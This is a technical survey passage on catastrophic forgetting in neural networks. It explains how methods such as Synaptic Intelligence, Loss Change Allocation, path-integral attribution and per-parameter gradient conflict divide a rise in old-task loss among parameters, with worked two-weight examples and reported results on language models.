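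A simple case shows why the formula divides by the squared distance. If the old-task loss is $\frac12 h\theta^2$ and training moves $\theta$ from $d$ to 0, the loss falls by $\frac12 hd^2$. Dividing by $d^2$ leaves $\frac12 h$, and with $c=1$ and a negligible $\xi$ the penalty is $\frac12 h\theta^2$, the old loss itself. The penalty can therefore approximate the old loss without any stored data from the old task.

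For the two-parameter loss above, the same reasoning gives $\Omega_a = 0.5$ and $\Omega_b = 2$. Synaptic Intelligence would penalize changes to $b$ four times as strongly as changes to $a$, even though both contributed equally to forgetting on that path. Its scores estimate how much forgetting a given movement would cause, whereas the contributions computed by Wiewel and Yang's method also depend on how far each parameter moved during the new task.

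Synaptic Intelligence adds little computation because it reuses the gradients from ordinary training, but the noise in those gradients makes its scores too large. If a parameter's true gradient is $g$, the gradient on a random batch is $g+n$, where the noise $n$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. A plain gradient step moves the parameter by $-\eta(g+n)$. Multiplying this movement by the same noisy gradient gives an average credit of $\eta(g^2+\sigma^2)$ instead of $\eta g^2$. With $g=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.3$, the credit is ten times too large. Zenke and colleagues compensate by usually choosing $c$ below one. Wiewel and Yang's calculation avoids this bias because it takes the movement from new-task examples and the gradient from old-task examples.

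The penalty worked well on small image tasks. On Split MNIST with a separate output layer for each pair of digits, an ordinary network's accuracy on the first two pairs fell to chance by the end, while a network with the penalty lost only a little accuracy. On ten differently shuffled versions of MNIST, the penalty kept accuracy on the first version high throughout.

Zenke and colleagues also compared the scores from different shuffled tasks. In ordinary training, the scores in the second layer became increasingly correlated, which suggests that successive tasks relied on the same weights. With the penalty, they stayed largely uncorrelated. Zenke and colleagues think this reuse probably caused the forgetting, but the evidence is indirect because they did not track the loss on old tasks along the training path for new ones.

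Researchers still use Synaptic Intelligence, now also in language models. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included it in a search over 90 combinations of methods for a model that learns 100 sets of questions and answers in sequence. The model retained an average of 1.2% of the answers with ordinary training, 8.1% with the best single method, and 34.9% with the best combination. That combination included a penalty on changing important weights, but the largest gains came from training on examples that the previous version of the model had generated and from merging each task's LoRA matrices into the main weights before starting the next task.

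### What Loss Change Allocation found about ordinary learning

Lan and colleagues' results on ordinary learning show how much the terms in these sums can cancel. In an average update, only 50.2% to 57.8% of the parameters that had any effect moved in a direction that lowered the training loss, depending on the network and the optimiser, and the rest raised it. Most parameters lowered the loss in about half of the updates and raised it in the other half.

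Much of this came from oscillation. In ResNet-20, a weight reversed direction about once every seven updates on average. Momentum carries a weight past the point where the loss is lowest, and the weight then raises the loss until it turns back. A parameter's net contribution can therefore be a small difference between large positive and negative amounts. If the same is true of forgetting, rankings of individual weights need accurate integration and repeated runs, while totals for whole layers should be more reliable.

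In ten runs of ResNet-20 trained with momentum, the first and last layers raised the training loss overall, while the other layers lowered it. Lan and colleagues then froze each of these two layers at its random initial values. Freezing the last layer lowered the final training loss, but freezing the first didn't, because the other layers, especially the nearby ones, then reduced the loss by less. In another network, AllCNN, the last layer also raised the loss overall, but freezing it made the final loss worse. A layer's contribution therefore doesn't predict the effect of freezing it, because the other layers then train differently.

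The timing of a layer's updates also affects whether it raises or lowers the loss. Lan and colleagues suspected that the last layer of ResNet-20 was reacting too late to changes in the other layers. With a momentum of 0.9, each update uses gradients that are on average nine steps old. As they reduced this delay for the last layer alone, its total went almost linearly from raising the loss to lowering it, while the totals of neighbouring layers got worse.

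### Larger models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used the full method on a large language model, dividing the rise in old-task loss among individual parameters over a whole run of new-task training. The computation and memory required are probably not the only reason. With a batch of old examples as large as the new-task batch, one extra gradient per update would roughly double the computation, as it did for Zhu and colleagues. Storing a running total for each parameter of a seven-billion-parameter model would take 28 gigabytes at four bytes per total.

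*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) extends Loss Change Allocation to chosen directions in parameter space, each of which can combine many weights, and to the loss on individual examples. In other recent work, Ruscio and colleagues integrate old-task loss along the updates of small language models, but divide it among parts of the optimiser's step instead of among parameters.

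*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact version for AdamW that divides each change in loss among parameters and training examples at once. The researchers applied it to EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, using 37 checkpoints from its original training. For each checkpoint, they simulated one update and averaged the gradient over 100 points along it, which took about 15 minutes on one Nvidia H100 processor. The average change in loss was about −0.0006, and the contributions summed to within 0.00000005 of it. Most of the improvement came from the MLP layers early in training, and the attention layers' share grew later. The researchers studied learning, not forgetting, and they say the method is not designed to give causal explanations.

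*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of forgetting in larger models. It applies the same decomposition to Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using passages that the final models could recite word for word. For passages that occurred more than five times in the training data, updates on other text tended to undo the memorisation, mainly in the lowest layers. Weight decay had a similar effect. Passages that the models had memorised from five or fewer occurrences were much less affected, which may be why they needed so little repetition. This forgetting was weaker in larger models.

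The calculation again covers one simulated update per saved version, so the study does not divide the total forgetting over a training run among parameters. The Pythia models also learned from one continuous stream of text rather than an old task followed by a new one. The saved versions lack the optimiser's running averages, so the researchers had to estimate one and leave out the other, momentum.

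They did, however, test whether the contributions they calculated identified parameters that matter. They ranked the parameters by how much each had helped the model memorise the passages, then set the highest-ranked ones to zero. When they ranked only parameters in the model's internal layers, zeroing a very small fraction of the parameters stopped the model from reciting the passages and barely changed its loss on other text. When they included the input embeddings, these dominated the ranking, and zeroing them made the model worse on both memorised and ordinary text. The researchers conclude that the embeddings' large contributions are a by-product of training and not a sign that the memories are stored there. The test covers parameters that helped the model memorise the passages, which may not be the ones whose later changes made the model forget them.

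## Whether a parameter's contribution is well defined

For a recorded training run, each parameter's contribution is a definite number. But two runs with the same starting and final parameter values can divide the same rise in loss differently among the parameters.

A network with two weights is enough to see this. It multiplies its input by $a$ and the result by $b$, and the old task is to return the input unchanged. For an input of one, the old-task loss and its gradient are

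$$L_A = \tfrac12(ab-1)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L_A}{\partial a} = (ab-1)\,b, \qquad \frac{\partial L_A}{\partial b} = (ab-1)\,a .$$

Old-task training has ended at $a = b = 1$, where the loss is zero.

### Different routes to the same network

Suppose training on a new task takes both weights from 1 to 2, which raises the old-task loss from 0 to 4.5. If $a$ moves first, the product $ab$ rises from 1 to 2 and the loss rises to 0.5. When $b$ then moves, the product rises to 4 and the loss to 4.5. The contributions are 0.5 for $a$ and 4.0 for $b$. If $b$ moves first, the two contributions swap. If the weights move together in a straight line, each contributes 2.25.

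A second destination, $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$, leaves the product at one, so there is no forgetting to divide. The contributions can still differ from zero:

| End point $(a, b)$ | Route | Contribution of $a$ | Contribution of $b$ | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | $a$ first | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| (2, 2) | $b$ first | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| (2, 2) | Straight line | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| (2, 0.5) | $a$ first | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
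| (2, 0.5) | $b$ first | −0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| (2, 0.5) | Straight line | 0.0625 | −0.0625 | 0 |
| (2, 0.5) | Product kept at 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even the sign of a parameter's contribution can depend on the route taken from the old weights to the new ones. Larger networks have many pairs of weights whose changes can offset each other. Lan and colleagues point out that in a network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves the loss the same.

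A weight can also end where it started and still have a large contribution. Let $a$ rise to 2, then $b$ rise to 2, and then $a$ return to 1. The loss ends at 0.5, of which $b$ contributes 4.0 and $a$ contributes 0.5 − 4.0 = −3.5.

A parameter's contribution describes a particular training run, not the weight's fixed role in the network. It can't be determined from the networks before and after training alone, and a large contribution does not mean that the weight stored the old task. Averages over repeated runs, such as those Wiewel and Yang report, describe a training procedure more reliably than a single run does, but they still depend on the optimiser and the order of the data.

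### Contributions and counterfactuals

A counterfactual measure compares the actual loss with the loss if one parameter had kept its old value. At (2, 2), returning either weight alone to its old value of 1 lowers the loss from 4.5 to 0.5. Each weight accounts for 89% of the forgetting by this measure, so the two shares add up to 178%.

The excess comes from the interaction between the weights. Moving either $a$ or $b$ alone raises the loss by 0.5, and the remaining 3.5 appears only when both move. Returning either weight to 1 removes that weight's 0.5 and the whole interaction, so both measurements count the 3.5. If each weight's share were instead the rise it causes when it moves alone, neither share would include the interaction, and the two would add up to only 22% of the total rise.

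Contributions avoid this because they are summed over many small steps. If both weights move by a small distance $\epsilon$, their separate effects are proportional to $\epsilon$ and their interaction to $\epsilon^2$. Halving the step size doubles the number of steps but divides the interaction within each step by four, so the total interaction within steps shrinks towards zero as the steps get smaller. The interaction still affects the result, because moving one weight changes the later gradient of the other. The route therefore determines how much of the 3.5 is attributed to each weight.

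The same problem arises in accounting. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, consider a firm whose spending is the amount it buys times the foreign price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86. Multiplying each change by the final values of the other two factors gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5 rather than 86.

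Counterfactual shares can also add up to less than 100%. If both weights fall to 0, the loss is 0.5, and returning either one to 1 has no effect because the product stays at zero. Each weight's share of the forgetting is therefore 0%, although the contributions still sum to 0.5. A share can also be negative. At (2, 0.5) nothing has been forgotten, but returning $b$ to 1 would raise the loss to 0.5, because the change in $b$ offset the change in $a$.

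These examples hold the other weight at its final value. Freezing a weight during training is a different experiment, because the other weights then adapt. Suppose the new task requires a product of 4. If $a$ stays at 1, training takes $b$ to 4, and the old-task loss is 4.5 again. Freezing $a$ therefore prevents none of the forgetting, although returning $a$ to 1 after ordinary training removes 89% of it. Ruscio and colleagues make the same distinction for changes to the optimiser, which alter the update itself and therefore the path over which they add up the loss. The causal shares in *A Deafening Silence* come from freezing one group of parameters at a time during training.

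Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) observe in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that people usually assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. A single parameter's contribution does not involve this comparison.

### Interactions near the old minimum

Near the end of old-task training, a general formula shows how much of the division depends on the route. Let $\Delta$ be the total movement during new-task training, $g$ the old-task gradient at its start, and $H$ the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry $h_{ij}$ is the rate at which the slope for parameter $i$ changes as parameter $j$ moves. For movements small enough that $H$ stays roughly constant,

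$$\Delta L_A \approx \sum_i g_i\Delta_i + \tfrac12\sum_{i,j} h_{ij}\,\Delta_i\Delta_j .$$

At a minimum of the old-task loss the gradient is zero, so the damage begins with the second sum. After a fraction $s$ of a straight path, the gradient is $sH\Delta$, and integrating it from 0 to 1 gives

$$C_i = \tfrac12\,\Delta_i\,(H\Delta)_i = \tfrac12 h_{ii}\Delta_i^2 + \tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i} h_{ij}\,\Delta_i\Delta_j .$$

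Each parameter receives the full effect of its own movement and half of each interaction with another parameter. Other routes between the same points change only how the interactions are divided. If every $h_{ij}$ with $i \neq j$ is zero, all routes give the same contributions. The loss $\frac12(a^2+4b^2)$ used above meets this condition.

Returning parameter $i$ to its old value would remove its own term and the whole of each interaction involving it. In the quadratic case, a parameter's contribution therefore equals its counterfactual share only if its interactions sum to zero.

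For the product network, all four entries of $H$ at (1, 1) equal one. If both weights increase by 0.1, each has an own term of 0.005 and half of the 0.01 interaction, so each contributes 0.01. If one weight increases by 0.1 and the other decreases by 0.1, the own terms are the same, but the interaction is −0.01 and cancels them. The true rises in loss are 0.022 and 0.00005, respectively. The formula is only accurate locally. For the full movement to (2, 2), it predicts a rise of 2, but the actual rise is 4.5.

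Large networks show a similar dependence on direction. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, compared the rise in old-task loss with forecasts from the old network. Forecasts using the gradient alone missed most of the rise or even predicted an improvement, while second-order forecasts, which include curvature, matched it well early in new-task training. Nearly 10% of the new-task movement, measured by squared length, lay along the 0.06% of directions in which the old-task loss curved most. Random movements caused negligible forgetting. The new-task movement still aligned with high-curvature directions when the old task was classifying photographs and the new one was judging the sentiment of text.

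The most strongly curved directions usually combine many weights, so interactions between weights may account for much of the forgetting. If so, the amount attributed to a single weight depends heavily on how the method divides those interactions.

*Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) finds that the gradient term is what matters when the network has not learned the old task well, so it can't always be left out. On a straight path, this term adds $g_i\Delta_i$ to each parameter's contribution and involves no interactions between parameters.

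Ordinary gradient descent doesn't follow a straight line. It moves quickly along strongly curved directions and slowly along the others. Zenke and colleagues derived the resulting split for a network learning a task with a quadratic loss. The starting displacement from the minimum is a sum of parts, one along each eigenvector of the Hessian. Let $\lambda_k$ be the curvature along the $k$-th eigenvector and $x_{ik}$ the entry for parameter $i$ in the part along it. The fall in loss credited to parameter $i$ is

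$$\omega_i = \sum_{k,l} \frac{\lambda_k\lambda_l}{\lambda_k+\lambda_l}\;x_{ik}\,x_{il} .$$

A straight path would replace the fraction with $(\lambda_k+\lambda_l)/4$, which can change the attribution substantially. Suppose two parameters have a curvature of 9 when they move equally in the same direction and 1 when they move equally in opposite directions. Training starts at (1, 0) and descends to the minimum at (0, 0), which lowers the loss by 2.5. On a straight path, the first parameter accounts for the entire decrease because the second stays at zero. On the path of gradient descent, the second parameter moves away from zero and back, and the formula attributes 0.8 of the 2.5 to it.

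The interactions can also be reported separately instead of divided. Ruscio and colleagues did this for two parts of Adam's update, the momentum left from earlier gradients and the current gradient. In one update of a Pythia model, curvature along the momentum part added 0.082 nats to old-task loss, curvature along the current-gradient part added 0.013, and their interaction removed 0.054. Dividing the interaction equally between the two parts would have made the effect of the current gradient negative. Separate reporting is practical for two parts, or for the ten pairs of layers in a five-layer network, but not for the more than six billion pairs of parameters in Wiewel and Yang's classifier, which has about 112,000 parameters.

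### What the axioms of path attribution guarantee

Researchers already use path integrals to explain a network's predictions. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced Integrated Gradients, which divides an output $F(x)$ among the parts of the input, such as the pixels of an image. The method starts from a neutral input $x'$, often a black image, and follows a straight line to the actual one:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + s(x-x')\big)\,ds .$$

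The straight-line split is Sundararajan and colleagues' method with parameters in place of pixels, old-task loss in place of the output, and the network before new-task training as the starting point. It needs only two saved networks and, in their experience with inputs, 20 to 300 gradient calculations. But it evaluates the loss at points that training may never have passed through. Their method has to choose a path because an input has no history, but a training run already follows one.

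The formula comes from economics, where the Aumann-Shapley method divides the cost of a joint project among participants with different demands. Its justification rests on axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable division should meet. Three of them carry over directly to forgetting:

- Completeness requires the contributions to add up to the change in loss.
- The dummy axiom gives zero to any parameter that the loss does not depend on.
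- Linearity means that contributions to an average loss over many examples are the averages of the contributions to each example's loss.

Every fixed path satisfies all three basic axioms. Friedman (2004) proved in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* that additive cost-sharing methods can be written as sums of path methods. The axioms therefore restrict the form of the answer but do not determine which path to use.

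Sundararajan and colleagues argued that one further condition, symmetry, leaves the straight line as the only choice. Symmetry requires that two variables receive equal credit if swapping them never changes the function and they have the same starting value and the same final value. At (2, 2) this rules out the two routes that move one weight at a time.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) found a gap in the argument. The economic theorems assume that costs never fall when demand rises, but a network's output can rise or fall as a variable increases. Without that assumption, paths on which a variable reverses direction also satisfy the basic axioms. The paper also cites earlier work that found other simple paths that preserve symmetry. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn,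 2023) repaired the claim. Among paths on which no variable reverses direction, the straight line is the only one that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance, which requires the result not to depend on a variable's units or zero point.

Real training paths are outside this class because weights often reverse direction, so the theorem doesn't show that contributions along a training path are the only reasonable division. This doesn't make the contributions wrong, because Wiewel and Yang's method records what happened between two fixed points, whereas the theorem identifies a fair way to divide the difference between them.

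Economists also use the Shapley-Shubik method, which changes one variable at a time and averages the results over all possible orders. At (2, 2) it agrees with the straight line and gives each weight 2.25. At (2, 0.5) it gives $a$ a contribution of 0.1875 and $b$ a contribution of −0.1875, three times the straight-line figures. Sun and Sundararajan proved that the two methods agree for all changes only if the function is a sum of terms that each depend on a single variable or are products in which no variable appears more than once. A quadratic loss has this form, but the product network's loss doesn't because it contains $a^2b^2$.

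Sundararajan and colleagues give a simpler example in which two attribution methods disagree. A function returns the smaller of two numbers, one rising from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change in the output to the first number, while Shapley-Shubik attributes half to each. The researchers say that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective. A whole network also has too many possible orders of changing its parameters to calculate Shapley-Shubik exactly.

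### Layers, directions and update modes

Contributions also depend on the coordinates used to describe the parameters. The product network can be described by the average $u = (a+b)/2$ and half the difference $v = (a-b)/2$, so that $ab = u^2 - v^2$. On the straight path to (2, 2), $v$ stays at zero, so $u$ contributes all 4.5. In the original coordinates, $a$ and $b$ each contribute half of that total for the same network and path.

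Some totals survive such a change. If new coordinates are fixed linear combinations of the weights in one layer, given by an invertible matrix $R$, then each movement $\delta$ in that layer becomes $R\delta$ and its gradient $g$ becomes $R^{-\top}g$. Their product is unchanged:

$$(R^{-\top}g)^\top (R\delta) = g^\top\delta .$$

Replacing the weights in a layer with combinations of them therefore changes the individual contributions but not the layer's total. Combinations that cross layers, such as $u$ and $v$ when $a$ and $b$ belong to different layers, do not preserve the layer totals. Changing the units of a single weight does not change even its own contribution, because its gradient shrinks by the same factor as its movement grows. Layer totals still depend on the route.

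Single weights are the natural unit for some purposes, such as deciding which weights to freeze, but directions that combine many weights may be more informative for others. The eigenvectors of the Hessian have an advantage because, for a quadratic loss, movements along different eigenvectors don't interact, so their contributions are the same whatever route the weights take. In a real network the Hessian changes during training, so this holds only approximately. Features, which are patterns in a network's activations, are another possible unit.

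At each saved version of the model, *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* adds the directions in which the loss curves most strongly, restricted to those perpendicular to the directions already chosen. It includes a curvature term in the loss it attributes to each direction. It then discards directions along which the average loss rose over training, to remove oscillations. A study of forgetting would have to omit this step, because its purpose is to find those directions.

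*Mode Dynamics* (Honarvar, 2026) takes its directions from the recorded weight updates themselves. It places all the updates side by side in a matrix and applies a singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions, or modes, that together reproduce every update. Each mode is a pattern in which many weights move in fixed proportions. The straight path to (2, 2) has only one mode, in which both weights rise together, so that mode would receive the whole 4.5. Honarvar studies ordinary learning and divides changes in a network's outputs among the modes, but the same modes could be used to divide old-task loss.

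In 51 saved versions of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, 20 of the 50 modes reproduced about 97% of the variation in how token scores changed on new text. The five modes with the largest effect on the outputs reproduced 73%, and the five with the most movement reproduced only 13%. Even the 20-mode reconstruction never predicted the same next token as the real model, because a prediction depends only on the highest of about 50,000 scores. A reconstruction can therefore have a small total error and still fail completely on the behaviour being studied.

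Honarvar also tested whether learning depends on the leading modes. A small transformer learned to find an earlier occurrence of a token and repeat the token that had followed it. Honarvar restarted training from the same initial weights and prevented any movement along the mode with the largest effect on the outputs. After 7,000 steps, accuracy on new sequences was 29.8%, compared with 95.7% without the block. Blocking a mode with a similar amount of movement but a smaller effect left accuracy at 89.1%. Shuffling the leading mode's entries within each weight matrix or bias vector before blocking it left accuracy at 95.7%, so the result depended on which weights moved together.

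These modes have their own limits as units of attribution. They depend on the parameter coordinates and on how often the researcher saved the model, and they are known only after training ends. A mode can also span every layer, and Honarvar does not trace the modes to particular components of a network.

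## Measuring gradient conflict for each parameter

Summing contributions over a whole training path requires an old-task gradient at every update. A method that takes less computation is to calculate one old-task gradient and one new-task gradient at the same point in training and multiply them parameter by parameter. If a parameter's product is negative, a plain gradient step on the new task will move that parameter in a direction that raises old-task loss.

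### From a gradient step to a product

Let $g^A_i$ and $g^B_i$ be the old-task and new-task gradients for parameter $i$. A plain gradient step on the new task moves the parameter by $\delta_i = -\eta\, g^B_i$. Substituting this movement into the first-order estimate of the change in old-task loss gives

$$\Delta L_A \approx \sum_i g^A_i\,\delta_i = -\eta \sum_i s_i, \qquad s_i = g^A_i\, g^B_i .$$

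A negative $s_i$ indicates gradient conflict, meaning that one task's loss would fall if the parameter increased and the other's would fall if it decreased. If $s_i$ is positive, moving the parameter in the same direction would lower both losses.

Suppose a network has two parameters, with an old-task gradient of (0.2, −0.1) and a new-task gradient of (−0.5, −0.3). Multiplying the two gradients for each parameter gives −0.10 and 0.03, which add up to −0.07. At a learning rate of 0.01, a gradient descent step on the new task should raise old-task loss by 0.0007. The first parameter adds 0.0010 and the second subtracts 0.0003.

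Every product is zero at an exact minimum of the old-task loss, so the measure is more useful when the old-task gradient is still sizeable, for example when a language model answers questions correctly but with low confidence.

With Adam, the old-task gradient has to multiply the actual movement, which can have the opposite sign to a plain step.

### Which questions a model forgets

*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used gradient products to study forgetting in five language models, Qwen2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) and LLaMA 3.2 (1 and 3 billion). The researchers tested each model on four sets of multiple-choice questions, covering academic subjects (MMLU), medical exams (MedQA), school science (ARC-C) and common sense (CSQA). The questions a model answered correctly were its old task, and the rest were its new task. After training on the new task,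 Qwen2.5 1.5B had learned 168 MMLU questions and forgotten 188, or 21.4% of those it had known.

They also computed the total product $\sum_i s_i$ for each old question, using that question's gradient and the gradient of the whole new task. Among the questions with a negative total, they compared the most negative third with the third closest to zero. On MMLU, Qwen 1.5B forgot 48.9% of the first group and 1.4% of the second. Models forgot more of the most negative third in all 20 combinations of model and question set, although the difference was sometimes tiny. On MedQA, LLaMA 3B forgot 12.6% of the first group and 11.1% of the second.

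Conflict may not be the only reason for this pattern. A question that the model only just answers correctly tends to have a large gradient, because the gradient of the loss grows as the probability of the right answer falls. The large gradient makes the total product large, and a small change to the parameters can also easily make the answer wrong. Comparing questions that the model had answered with equal confidence would separate the effect of conflict from the effect of low confidence.

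Gradient conflict between whole tasks is also related to forgetting. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which the new task changed gradually from a copy of the old task to its reverse. As the new task changed, the two tasks' gradients became more opposed and forgetting increased. However, the paper treats gradient overlap as a local diagnostic, not a complete theory of forgetting.

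### Counts and sums

Yang and colleagues then divided the total product among parameters. Here "helpful" parameters have positive products and "harmful" ones negative products. Some of their results were:

| Model and questions | Share of parameters that are harmful | Sum of helpful products | Sum of harmful products | Net | Old questions forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 52.3% | +692 | −1,851 | −1,159 | 21.4% |
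| Qwen 1.5B, MedQA | 57.9% | +567 | −3,186 | −2,619 | 46.5% |
| Qwen 3B, CSQA | 47.1% | +2,703 | −3,276 | −573 | 12.3% |
| Qwen 7B, ARC-C | 48.8% | +433 | −664 | −231 | 1.7% |
| LLaMA 1B, MMLU | 65.9% | +2,116 | −64,263 | −62,147 | 17.0% |
| LLaMA 1B, MedQA | 76.0% | +54 | −116,388 | −116,334 | 13.4% |

Yang and colleagues say the harmful share is typically 50% to 75%. In the Qwen models it ranged from 47% to 58%, which is close to the 50% that random signs would give. A share near one half is therefore weak evidence of which parameters cause forgetting.

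The huge number of parameters also doesn't make a small departure from 50% meaningful, because the signs are not independent. At a single text position, each entry in a weight matrix's gradient is a number for its row times a number for its column. If each task's gradient came from one position, then in a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, 2,000 row and column signs would determine the signs of all one million products of the two tasks' gradients. Averaging over many positions weakens this dependence but doesn't remove it.

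The sums are more informative. For Qwen 1.5B on MMLU, the average harmful product was about 2.4 times as large as the average helpful one. For Qwen 3B on CSQA, most parameters were helpful, but the sum was still negative because the harmful products were larger.

Even the net does not reliably predict how much a model will forget. Across the four question sets, Qwen 1.5B and Qwen 7B forgot more when the net was more negative, but LLaMA 1B forgot least on MedQA, where its net was most negative. Comparing models is harder still because their gradients differ in scale. LLaMA 1B's net on MMLU was more than 50 times as negative as Qwen 1.5B's, but LLaMA 1B forgot a smaller share of its questions.

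### Updating only the helpful parameters

Yang and colleagues turned the measurement into a training rule, Collaborative Parameter Learning. At each update, the rule moves the parameters whose products are zero or positive and freezes the others. The first-order change in old-task loss is then

$$\Delta L_A \approx -\eta \sum_{i:\, s_i \ge 0} s_i \;\le\; 0 .$$

With all the old questions available for computing the products, Qwen 1.5B again learned 168 MMLU questions but forgot none, compared with 188 under ordinary training. On CSQA it learned 147 questions and forgot none, while under ordinary training it learned 86 and forgot 163. Adapting the rule to Adam gave a similar result. On MMLU the model learned 648 questions and forgot none, while under ordinary training with Adam it learned 647 and forgot 203. When the researchers merged all four question sets, the model forgot 91.7% of its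 old questions under ordinary training and none with the rule.

To first order, this outcome follows from the rule, which removes every update that would raise old-task loss. The experiments still add information, because the formula assumes very short steps and covers only the average loss. A model could lower its average loss and still get some old questions wrong. But zero forgetting on the questions used to choose the updates is not independent evidence that the frozen parameters caused the forgetting.

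A harder test used half of the old questions to choose the updates and the other half to measure forgetting. The researchers also compared the rule with replay of the available half. Qwen 1.5B gave these results:

| Questions | Forgotten: ordinary | Forgotten: replay | Forgotten: helpful only | Learned: ordinary | Learned: replay | Learned: helpful only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 110 | 61 | 46 | 178 | 157 | 179 |
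| MedQA | 143 | 58 | 33 | 208 | 124 | 243 |
| ARC-C | 49 | 14 | 9 | 104 | 86 | 116 |
| CSQA | 94 | 28 | 18 | 86 | 70 | 147 |

The rule reduced forgetting by 58% to 82% (Yang and colleagues give the lower figure as 59.1%). Replay reduced forgetting by 45% to 71%, so access to old data probably accounts for much of the benefit. The rule still led to less forgetting and more learning than replay on every question set.

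The protection was also incomplete when the wording of the questions changed. The researchers trained the model with two prompt formats and tested it with two others. In this test, the model forgot 263 MMLU questions after ordinary training and 98 after training with the rule. Across the four sets, the rule reduced forgetting by 63% to 77%.

### Projection and random masks

Another way to avoid first-order forgetting is to change the direction of the whole update, without freezing any parameter. Orthogonal gradient descent, one of seven methods Yang and colleagues used for comparison, removes the components of the new-task gradient that lie along stored old-task gradients. With this method, Qwen 1.5B forgot only 6 MMLU questions, but it learned 128 new ones instead of 168. The method can therefore prevent nearly all the forgetting without identifying which parameters are harmful.

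In the two-parameter example, freezing the harmful first parameter leaves an update based on the gradient (0, −0.3). The simplest projection removes only the part of the new-task gradient that lies along the single old-task gradient, which leaves (−0.22, −0.44). Both parameters still move, but their effects on old-task loss cancel. To first order, new-task loss falls by $0.242\eta$ with projection and $0.09\eta$ with freezing, compared with $0.34\eta$ for an ordinary step.

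This also holds beyond the example. Where the total product is negative, the projected gradient is the closest vector to the new-task gradient that does not raise old-task loss to first order. The gradient with harmful entries set to zero also avoids raising the loss, so it can be no closer, and it never gives more first-order progress on the new task. Freezing has the advantage of lowering old-task loss, which leaves some room for errors from curvature. Orthogonal gradient descent probably learned less than the freezing rule because it has to avoid many old gradients at once.

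A second comparison would freeze the same number of parameters at random. Yang and colleagues did not include this comparison among their seven baselines. To first order, updating a random half of the parameters should, on average, halve both the rise in old-task loss and the progress on the new task in each step. Training longer to learn the same amount should then cancel the benefit.

Freezing randomly chosen parameters can greatly reduce forgetting. *HFT* (2024) reports that updating half of a language model's parameters and freezing the rest substantially reduced forgetting. *Model-Dowser* (2026) compares random selection with selection by an importance score in models that process both images and text. After ordinary training, the score on earlier abilities was 13.8. It was 39.2 when a random half of the parameters was updated, and 47.5 when the half was chosen by importance score. All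 three methods scored about 92 on the new task. Random selection thus gave about three quarters of the improvement achieved with the importance score, so comparing a selection rule only with ordinary training can greatly overstate the rule's value.

Choosing parameters by a gradient score can do worse than choosing them at random. In *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on code, medicine, law, mathematics and creative writing in turn. They used LoRA and updated only 10% of the parameters in B, one of the two matrices LoRA adds. They chose these parameters either by largest average gradient on 64 general instructions or at random.

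The random choice led to less forgetting in all seven repetitions, with an average rise in old-task loss of 0.294 instead of 0.449. About 80% of the difference came from the medical task, and the accuracy results were inconclusive. The random version also fitted each task less closely while training on it, which may be why it forgot less. Sun and colleagues ranked parameters by gradient size and did not compare the signs of old-task and new-task gradients, so their result doesn't refute the rule based on gradient conflict, but it shows why that rule needs a random mask of equal size as a control.

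### From one step to a whole run

Collaborative Parameter Learning only has to predict the next step, because it can recompute the products at every update. Forecasting a whole run from its start is much harder. Su and Zhang's linear model predicted the effects of small changes accurately, but all five forecasts of forgetting based on it failed.

In their main experiments, Su and Zhang taught a model 320 invented associations, selected 64 of them as protected facts and then trained it on 128 new ones. They tracked each protected fact's margin, the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong answer. They counted a fact as forgotten if its margin fell below zero at any check during the run, which usually lasted 40 steps.

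To measure how the margins respond to parameter changes, they nudged the parameters along eight directions derived from the gradients of the margins. They then continued training on the same batches in the same order and recorded how the margins changed. Unlike a gradient product at one moment, these responses include the later effects of a nudge. The linear model adds up the responses to predict the effect of any combination of small nudges.

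The five forecasts failed in different ways. One estimated each fact's probability of being forgotten, with an average error of 0.060, slightly above the researchers' limit of 0.05. Another predicted that changing the direction of added noise would change the forgetting rate by 0.145, but the measured change was 0.032. A third used changes in the response to rank facts by prediction error, but the correlation fell from 0.639 on the original data to 0.075 on new facts.

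Much of the difficulty comes from how far the parameters move. In Qwen3-0.6B, Su and Zhang checked the linear model for movements of up to 0.08, but forgetting a typical fact took a movement of about 1.4. Random variation between batches alone moved the parameters about 0.77 in 40 steps. Every run therefore went beyond the range where they had checked the linear model, whether or not it caused forgetting.

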